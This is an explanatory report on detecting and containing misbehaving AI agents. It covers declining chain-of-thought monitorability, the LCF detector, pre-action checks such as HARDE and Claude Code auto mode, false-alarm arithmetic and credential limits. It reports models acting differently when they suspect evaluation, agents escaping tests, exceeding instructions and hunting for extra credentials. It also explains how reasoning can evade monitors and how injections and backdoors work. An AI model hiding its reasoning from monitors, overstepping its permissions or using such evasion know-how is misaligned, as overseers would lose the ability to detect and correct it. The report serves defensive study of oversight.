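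Researchers have no complete record of what caused a model's answer, so they can't directly check whether its reasoning text is accurate. They rely on indirect measurements, such as how much a model can work out without writing anything down. A monitor can read a plan that the model has to write out, but if the model can plan without writing, innocent-looking text is much weaker evidence that it isn't planning something harmful.

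AISI tested how well models could solve mathematics problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest that any earlier model had solved would take the student about six. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and skill at mathematics may not carry over to every kind of decision. Still, choosing an upload site is far simpler than solving a 40-minute competition problem, so a model of this kind could presumably weigh up the company's rule and the deadline without writing about either.

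A second indirect measure is how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that this ability was low across leading models, and took the result as reassuring. AISI's December results are less reassuring. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out material that testers told them to omit, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words of reasoning. The models were following explicit instructions, and AISI has no figure for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

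OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for the causes of both trends. Models that learned to predict text better in initial training were also better at reasoning without writing, and some changes to a model's architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models could both increase a model's control over its reasoning text. OpenAI calls its two measures "imperfect proxies" but concludes that reasoning text will become harder to monitor as models become more capable. Developers can't easily give up the methods that increase control because they are standard ways to improve a model.

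Models may also write differently when they suspect someone is watching. In 96% of runs in one AISI test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was present. Test results may therefore be a poor guide to the reasoning a model writes when working in a company's mailbox, where it has less cause to expect a reader.

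AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws these results together and finds that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. Model developers largely agree. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI has reported a marked fall in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning.

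AISI still expects monitors to be useful where bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out. An intrusion that lasts for days fits that description, but a single upload to the wrong site doesn't. The upload is closer to the situation that *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes, in which monitoring can fail because the reasoning is the main clue that something went wrong.

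The decline in monitorability may not be inevitable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning text is informative about its output, as measured by mutual information (how much knowing one thing helps to predict another). This training improved monitoring for all three tested models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, each for a different reason. It also helped with models whose reasoning had not been degraded. However, text can predict an output without explaining it. If a model writes "I will upload the report to this site", the text predicts the upload but gives no reason for it.

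Customers of the hosted models see at most a summary of the model's reasoning, so they have less evidence than the researchers about what caused its behavior. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of Claude's reasoning, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a brief doubt about who owned the upload site would count as a key idea.

### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints

Someone who runs the model can skip the text and measure the internal state. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, April 2026) describes such a detector, called LCF.

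A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its hidden state. Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the study, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. On ordinary input, the hidden state changes fairly smoothly from one layer to the next. Min and colleagues expected an attack to redirect the model's processing and so cause unusual jumps.

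LCF takes its measurements at the last token of the input, after the model has processed the whole prompt and before it writes anything. If hₗ is the hidden state after layer l, the change to the next layer is

δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ

To learn what is normal, LCF first processes 200 harmless examples and calculates the mean μₗ and standard deviation σₗ of every number in δₗ. It can then give each layer of a new input a score:

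sₗ = ‖(δₗ − μₗ) / σₗ‖

Dividing by the standard deviation matters because some numbers normally vary much more than others. Suppose one number usually changes by 0.2 between two layers, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and now changes by 0.7. Another usually changes by 3, with a standard deviation of 2, and now changes by 5. The second change is 2 above its mean, which is one standard deviation. The first is only 0.5 above its mean, but that is five standard deviations, so it adds far more to the score. The double bars stand for the length of the whole list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

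LCF puts the layers' scores on a common scale, which gives a list z with one entry per layer, and combines them into a single number:

D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄))

Here z̄ is the average list for the harmless examples, and P describes how the layers' scores normally vary together. Because of P, a moderate rise across several layers can produce a high D even if no single layer's score is unusual. Two hundred examples are too few to estimate P reliably for up to 48 layers, so LCF stabilizes the estimate with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard statistical correction.

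The alarm threshold is the value of D that 90% of the harmless examples fall below. To avoid overly favorable results, LCF scores each example against an estimate of P made from the other 199. If the D of a new input exceeds the threshold, the software returns a safe standard message instead of the model's answer.

### What LCF caught

Min and colleagues tested LCF on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller and older than the models most companies now rent. The tests covered jailbreaks, prompt injection and backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained a model to show when the input contains a particular trigger. The ranges in the table run from the worst model to the best.

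| Threat | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors, 56 combinations of model, task and attack | 90.6–99.3% | 12.5–15.7% |
| Jailbreaks with a well-known role-play template | 92–100% | 13–22% |
| Jailbreaks with a computer-generated suffix | 65.5–99% | 13–22% |
| Jailbreaks with gentler role-play | 62–100% | 13–22% |
| Instructions planted as text in emails or coding questions | 100% | 13–19% |
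| Code planted in emails | 100% | 13–19% |
| Code planted in coding questions | 43–100% | 13–19% |

The paper's headline figures for backdoors are a little better because they leave out two of the 56 combinations. LCF added almost no delay, and throughput stayed within 0.1% of normal on the two models where it was measured.

LCF caught every planted text instruction it was tested on. These came from BIPIA, the benchmark on which the text classifier Prompt Guard 2 caught only 10.4% in an earlier test. But the two figures don't show which is better, because Prompt Guard 2's threshold allowed 1% false alarms and LCF's allowed at least 13%. LCF had also learned what was normal from harmless texts in the same benchmark. When it learned from general instructions instead, the results didn't carry over to emails or coding questions.

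A false-alarm rate of 15% would be hard to tolerate in an agent. If false alarms were independent, about 39% of jobs with three model calls, like the address change on order 4471, would have at least one answer replaced by the standard message. A company could raise the threshold, but the paper's recall figures would no longer apply.

LCF also takes all its measurements before the model starts to write. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it produces an action, and if a plan to break a rule first appears halfway through those tokens, LCF has already passed the input as normal.

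### Why an unusual pattern doesn't reveal an intention

D measures how far an input's pattern is from the patterns of 200 harmless inputs. Inputs can be unusual for many reasons, and false alarms occur when the reason is innocent. LCF also flagged the many harmless instructions in BIPIA, because the model had switched tasks and the calculation does not depend on whether the new task would hurt anyone.

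Bad behaviour can also look normal. In the two combinations that Min and colleagues left out of their headline figures, the model had learned its backdoor so thoroughly that it misbehaved even without the trigger. Its internal patterns were almost the same with and without the trigger, and about 77% of the triggered inputs got past LCF. This is a problem for using such a detector on an agent that breaks rules by its own choice. If a model treats company rules as optional whenever a deadline is close, that may be how it normally works, and so part of the baseline.

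The location of the disturbance gives only a weak clue to its cause. Min and colleagues found signs that jailbreaks disturb the early layers most, prompt injections the middle ones, and backdoors the later ones. But in seven of 14 backdoor cases in Llama-3, the clearest sign was in the middle layers, where an injection would also appear. LCF doesn't use depth in its verdict, because it merges all the layers into one score so that a single threshold can cover every kind of attack.

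The threats in the study included neither misunderstandings nor unprompted breaches of instructions. Min and colleagues could test backdoors and injections because they had created them and so knew the cause of each result. Testing a detector of intentions would require runs in which somebody already knew what the model intended. At present, people can learn that only from the model's behaviour and its own account, and they could not distinguish between the three explanations for the upload using the same kinds of evidence.

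### Stopping the effect or finding the cause

One view is that a company can secure an agent without knowing why it acted. Like the earlier rules about credentials and bulk deletions, a rule against unapproved uploads works whatever led the agent to act, even if the agent runs on a rented model whose reasoning the company can't read. An agent's effects are also easier to verify than its reasoning. The kernel's record of a connection doesn't depend on the model's honesty, and it won't become less reliable as models improve, as reasoning text may.

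This view is convincing for harms that someone can describe in advance, but the rule has to exist before the event. An agent that breaks rules to meet deadlines will run into obstacles that nobody thought of, and a company that has recorded only effects will learn about each one separately. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) makes a related criticism of the AI companies. After agents escaped from tests and reached real systems in the summer of 2026, the companies moved quickly to contain them, but the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what the models can do.

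Knowing the cause matters most when nobody attacked the agent. With no hostile message to delete or intruder to shut out, the fix has to be to the agent itself or the instructions people gave it. Responsibility also depends on the cause. A planted message points to a criminal, an ambiguous request may point to the company, and a model that knowingly ignored its instructions points to its maker. Winter (2026) similarly argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. In *Loss of Oversight*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues count incident investigation as part of oversight, alongside audits before release and monitoring in use.

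The two views suit people with different access, so they conflict less than they seem to. A company that rents its model can block uploads today but can't do much about the model's internal state. The provider can read the full reasoning, record the internal state, and compare the incident with similar ones from other customers. But the provider first needs a report of the incident, which would start from the customer's trace.

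## Acting on an alert, and what delay and false alarms cost

A company whose agent has uploaded a stock report to the wrong site can ask the site to delete it, but can't be sure that no copy remains. If the harness had held the upload until a check finished, the check might have stopped it. But harmless uploads would also have to wait, and the check would wrongly refuse some of them.

### Before the action or after it

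Blocking is most useful where harm quickly becomes permanent. In the import job, a check before step 5 could have kept the password inside the company. An alert a minute later would have been too late for that, but the company could still have changed the password before anyone used it. An alert a week later might only have helped the company explain a break-in. With the address change on order 4471, an alert is nearly as good as a block until the parcel leaves the warehouse.

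A detector that alerts after the action can use the complete run, while a check before the action has only the run so far. Alerting afterwards also leaves time to wait for kernel and cloud records that arrive late and to call a slow model. A false alarm then takes some of an analyst's time but doesn't stop anyone's work.

Microsoft (2026) offers such checks in Copilot Studio, its service for building agents. Before each tool call, the service sends the proposed call to a security system, which replies with "allow" or "block". In Microsoft's example for developers, an agent tries to email a customer with an outsider in the blind-copy field, and the check blocks the call. The check would not have caught the malicious postmark-mcp tool, which added its recipient only after receiving the call.

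If the security system doesn't reply within one second, the agent runs the tool anyway, although Microsoft lets administrators choose to block it instead. The GPT-5.5 judge that Lan and colleagues tested took an average of 3.9 seconds per text. Under the default setting, such a slow judge would rarely stop a tool call. If a company blocked late calls instead, a fault in the security system would stop all the company's agents.

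Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a way to make checks faster. Fixed rules allow low-risk actions, such as reading files and editing code inside the project. For other actions, a language model instructed to err towards blocking gives a one-word verdict. Only if that verdict is "block" does the model reason at length about the same action. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. However, in a set of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

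If errors are independent, a 0.4% false-alarm rate gives a 55% chance of at least one wrong refusal over 200 tool calls, so what happens after a refusal matters. In Copilot Studio, a block ends the agent's processing and the user gets a notice. Claude Code returns the refusal to the model with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands over to a person, or ends the run if nobody is there.

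### Which responses the company can undo

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting an agent's actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they could do. The same criteria can help in choosing a response to an alert.

| Response | What it can achieve | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a person before the action | Stops the action if the person notices the danger | A refusal, yes; approval of a permanent action, no |
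| Refuse one tool call | Stops that call, though the agent may try another route | Yes, unless a deadline has passed |
| Suspend the agent | Stops its further tool calls | Yes, if the harness has saved the state of the run |
| End the run | Stops its further tool calls | Only by starting again, with completed steps still in place |
| Cut the machine off from the network | Stops a hostile script on it from sending data | Yes, but the interruption may lose work |
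| Restore altered data | Repairs the change | Yes, if the company keeps the version it replaces |
| Withdraw credentials | Locks out anyone using them, including a thief elsewhere | It can issue new ones, but programs that used the old ones fail until then |

None of these responses brings back data that has left the company. Some can also do harm if the alarm is false. Ending a run after the assistant cancels an order but before it issues the refund leaves the customer with neither the goods nor the money. Withdrawing the credentials of a role that 40 agents share stops all 40. Replacing a key that only one agent uses affects only that agent, so suspicion is enough to justify it.

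How much a company can undo depends largely on decisions it made before the alert. A July 2026 report from the United Nations University recommends that actions that change something be interruptible, resumable and reversible. For example, if the order system keeps previous addresses, staff can undo a wrong change in seconds, so the company can let the assistant work without checking every change first.

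### How well people check

Asking a person to approve an action is less safe than it sounds, because people approve almost everything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts. Of these testers, 13.6% refused it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

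Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so their 13.6% may understate how careful people are with their own files. Lower stakes don't explain the decline over a session as easily. That decline fits the argument of *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) that a guard which asks more often can be less safe, because each routine approval makes the next one more automatic. In the same paper, reviewers labeled 125 agent actions as risky or not. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so whether an alert counts as false can depend on who reviews it.

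Many approval prompts also lack the information a person needs to make a decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

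*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested designs that tie each approval to specific effects. On harmless AgentDojo tasks, these designs averaged 0.75 approval prompts per task and wrongly blocked none of the 97 tasks, but software acted as the approver. The paper also notes that an approval protects only against the effects named in the prompt. For example, an employee's approval of an email to the auditors doesn't protect against a hidden second recipient.

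### HARDE

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HARDE*, describe a design that checks actions before they run but tries to interrupt less harmless work. It adds three parts to the harness:

- The trigger examines each proposed tool call and lets it run, blocks it, or sends it to the monitor.
- The monitor is a language model that receives the user's request, the run so far and the proposed call. It returns a verdict with a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and a reason.
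- The feedback part turns the verdict into advice for the agent, and can clean hostile text out of the agent's input.

In one test, a user asked an agent to upload new files to GitHub. One file contained a planted instruction to give an outsider access to the repository, and the agent proposed sending an invitation. The monitor scored the call at 95, above its threshold of 75, because the instruction came from a file, not the user. The harness blocked the invitation and told the agent to continue with the upload. The agent then replaced the tampered file with a clean copy and finished the job. A fixed rule against invitations would also have blocked ordinary ones to colleagues.

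The best settings differ between tasks and between monitors, so another model, Claude Opus 4.7, tunes the design. It first changes each part separately and writes a guide from the results. It then revises one part per round for up to ten rounds. Liu and colleagues keep the version that scores best on a few practice cases and test it on others.

They score each version by safe success, the share of cases in which the attack fails and the agent also completes the user's task:

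SS = (1/N) Σ (1 − aᵢ) uᵢ

N is the number of cases. In case i, aᵢ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and uᵢ is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. A guard that blocks everything scores zero, and so does an agent that completes every task but carries out every attack.

The table gives the results with a small monitor, Qwen3-8B. The AgentDyn cases contain instructions planted in tool results, and the selected Agent-SafetyBench cases contain false or malicious information from the agent's surroundings.

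| Defence | Safe success on AgentDyn | Safe success on Agent-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 62.7% |
| Monitor at every step | 13.6% | 65.5% |
| HARDE | 94.7% | 74.7% |

On AgentDyn, calling the monitor at every step stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than 14% of its tasks. The undefended agent had already resisted 87% of the attacks, so the monitor had few left to stop but could still block a lot of legitimate work. Liu and colleagues attribute the excessive blocking to the small model's difficulty judging long runs. With a larger monitor, HARDE scored 93.5% and 76.4%, almost the same as with the small one, which suggests good tuning made up for much of the small model's weakness.

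Some Agent-SafetyBench attacks make the agent repeat false information to its user without any harmful tool call. An action monitor has nothing to block in these cases, and Liu and colleagues found that cleaning the agent's input was more useful.

Every case in the table contains an attack, but almost no live runs do. In a separate test without attacks, the agent completed 94% of AgentDyn tasks with HARDE and 90% without a defence, so the tuned checks don't seem to interfere with ordinary work. However, the tuning used practice cases from the same benchmarks as the final tests. When Liu and colleagues reused a guide written for the larger monitor with the smaller one, safe success on AgentDyn fell substantially. A company would probably have to repeat the tuning for its own agents and whenever it changed monitors.

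### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose a share p of all runs contain an attack, and a detector has recall r and false-alarm rate f. The detector correctly flags a share rp of all runs and wrongly flags a share f(1 − p). Its precision is therefore

rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a company has 100,000 runs a day and attackers succeed in 10 of them, so p is 0.0001. A detector with r = 0.98 and f = 0.01 would do very well on most benchmarks. Each day it would raise about 10 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision would be just under 1%. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take 84 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than ten people.

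Better recall would hardly help, because a detector that caught every attack would add only one real alert every five days. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove 900 false alerts a day. This is why Liu compared text detectors at a strict false-alarm rate.

One injection detector in *PIDS-Bench* (2026) had a precision of 89% when a tenth of the texts were attacks, but its precision would fall to 7% at one attack per 1,000 texts. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' traces. Depending on the evaluation, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

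Abbasi and colleagues then calculated how several detectors would perform if 2% of runs were attacked, which is still 200 times the rate in the example above. One simple detector ranked a random attack above a random harmless run 88% of the time, but would raise about 12 false alerts for every real one. Its precision was 11.7% if the harmless runs were all ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. AlignmentCheck, the part of LlamaFirewall that compares an agent's actions with its user's request, had a precision of 9.6% on AgentDojo with an open Llama model and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDrift, its precision was higher with Llama (7.3%) than with Sonnet (5.4%), so a company can't assume that a newer model will fix low precision.

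Low precision can still be acceptable if the response causes little disruption. At 1,000 false alerts to 10 real ones, pausing every flagged run is worthwhile if the average attack does more than about 100 times as much harm as a pause. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) similarly suggests that fraud detection may justify more false alarms when an alert leads to a phone call before a large transfer than when it blocks routine calls. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions. If all 10 attacks were among 2,000 runs that move money or send data outside the company, checking only those runs would leave about 20 false alerts, and a third of all alerts would be real. The company would then miss any attack that did harm through other runs.

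### Requiring two signals to agree

The company could add a second detector with the same recall and false-alarm rate, and alert only when both flag a run. If their errors are independent, the chance that both flag a harmless run is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, which leaves about 10 false alerts a day. The chance that both catch an attack is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%, so nearly 10 real alerts remain. Precision rises from 1% to about 49%.

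Independence here means that once we know whether a run is harmless or attacked, one detector's result gives no further information about the other's. Real detectors often aren't independent, because the same unusual feature can set off both. For example, a harmless security report that quotes an attack might trigger both a text filter and a language model judge. If the second detector also flagged a fifth of the first detector's false alarms, there would be 200 false alerts a day instead of 10, and precision would be below 5%.

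Abbasi and colleagues found evidence that false alarms from different detectors tend to fall on the same kinds of run. Three of their detectors used different information about the agent's behaviour, but all three flagged harmless runs that resembled attacks more often than ordinary harmless runs.

If the company alerts when either detector flags a run, it misses an attack only when both detectors do. That would happen about once every 250 days if their errors were independent, and every five days if they always missed the same attacks. In either case, the company would have more false alerts than with one detector, unless the false alarms coincided exactly.

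Signals from different sources should share fewer errors, because a text filter's alert about a web page and a kernel record of an unexpected connection can be wrong for different reasons. But a single step in an attack can defeat two layers. Anthropic's second check never receives tool results, so a hostile web page can't influence it directly. If the page misleads the agent, however, the agent may propose an action that looks like part of the user's task, and that action can pass the second check too.

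### What monitoring costs

A monitor needs access to much of the data that the company is trying to protect. In Copilot Studio, the data for each check includes the user's latest message, recent conversation, earlier tool results, the agent's stated reason for the tool call, and identifiers for the user and the organisation. Microsoft warns that an outside security provider may process and store this data in another region under different policies. If the order assistant handles medical supplies, its customers' health details could go to a company they don't know.

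Removing private details before storage helps, and the harness that Jin and colleagues describe passes on redacted event records. But an investigator may later need what was removed. If the log omits email addresses, for example, the investigator can't tell from it that the assistant sent a file to the wrong one. Storing full text for a short time and only identifiers for longer is a reasonable compromise, though the full text may be gone by the time a planted note takes effect weeks later.

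When a second model acts as the monitor, every call to it costs money and adds delay. The two stages in Claude Code keep the cost down because most actions get only a one-word verdict and the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's processing. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging users on several plans for the extra tokens, so it covers that cost itself. A company that builds its own monitor has to pay for the calls.

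**Hostile text.** Any language model that monitors an agent's trace, including AgentSight's second model, can be manipulated by instructions planted in the trace. Anthropic addresses this by removing tool results and the agent's own explanations, which might also lead the monitor to a bad decision. The monitor receives only the user's messages and the tool calls. In the import job, it could still block step 5, because nothing in the employee's request justifies sending a settings file to a stranger.

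This protection deprives the monitor of some useful evidence. If an agent asks to cancel a job by its number, the monitor can't determine whether the number came from a database or the agent made it up. HARDE's monitor, by contrast, caught the GitHub invitation partly because it had read the tampered file and could trace the invitation to it. Anthropic uses a separate filter that checks tool results and adds a warning to the agent's input when a passage looks hostile.

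It is hard to tell how much Anthropic's checks contribute. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, made 720 injection attempts against each of three recent Claude models with the checks on, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with the checks off, so the models themselves accounted for most of the resistance. The tester had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so attackers who adapted to the newer ones might do better.

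### Limiting access beforehand

McDaniel (2026), in *AI Agent Threat Response*, argues that companies should prioritize limiting credentials over detection. An agent that uses a valid key looks normal until the surrounding sequence of actions reveals a problem, and it acts so fast that it may have used the key before anyone responds. The damage then depends mainly on what the key could access. McDaniel reports that in one wave of credential-stealing malware, over 44% of the compromised developers' machines held more than ten valid credentials in plain text. An agent running on such a machine could often use them too.

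McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials, but the argument doesn't depend on that. A key that a company has removed can't leak, whether or not a detector would have recognised the attack. Limits also help when there is no attack. Anthropic records a case in which Claude hit a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials. The search would have been harmless if there had been none to find.

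But an agent needs some access to be useful, and an attacker can misuse whatever access remains. The order assistant, for example, has to be able to change addresses. Jin and colleagues built their harness around permissions, but they still list the use of a legitimate capability for the wrong purpose as one of the threats it faces. They also say the harness can't guarantee how an outside service will behave after the harness authorises a request. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked.

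Narrower permissions can shrink this remainder. The company could let the assistant change addresses only on orders the employee handles, and only before dispatch. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that permissions chosen in advance may not fit later situations. A rule strict enough to prevent every wrong change would also block some changes that customers want.

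The disagreement is therefore mostly about order and emphasis, and McDaniel also recommends runtime detection for manipulation that nobody can predict. Removing access that an agent doesn't need is clearly better than monitoring it, because removal raises no alerts. Limits on the access it does need can reduce the damage, but the company still needs detection.

McDaniel also recommends honeytokens, fake credentials that a company plants and monitors. No legitimate task requires them, so their false-alarm rate should be close to zero, and an alert can be credible even when attacks are very rare. An agent that goes looking for credentials on its own, as Claude did, could set one off without any attacker, but the company would still want to know about it.
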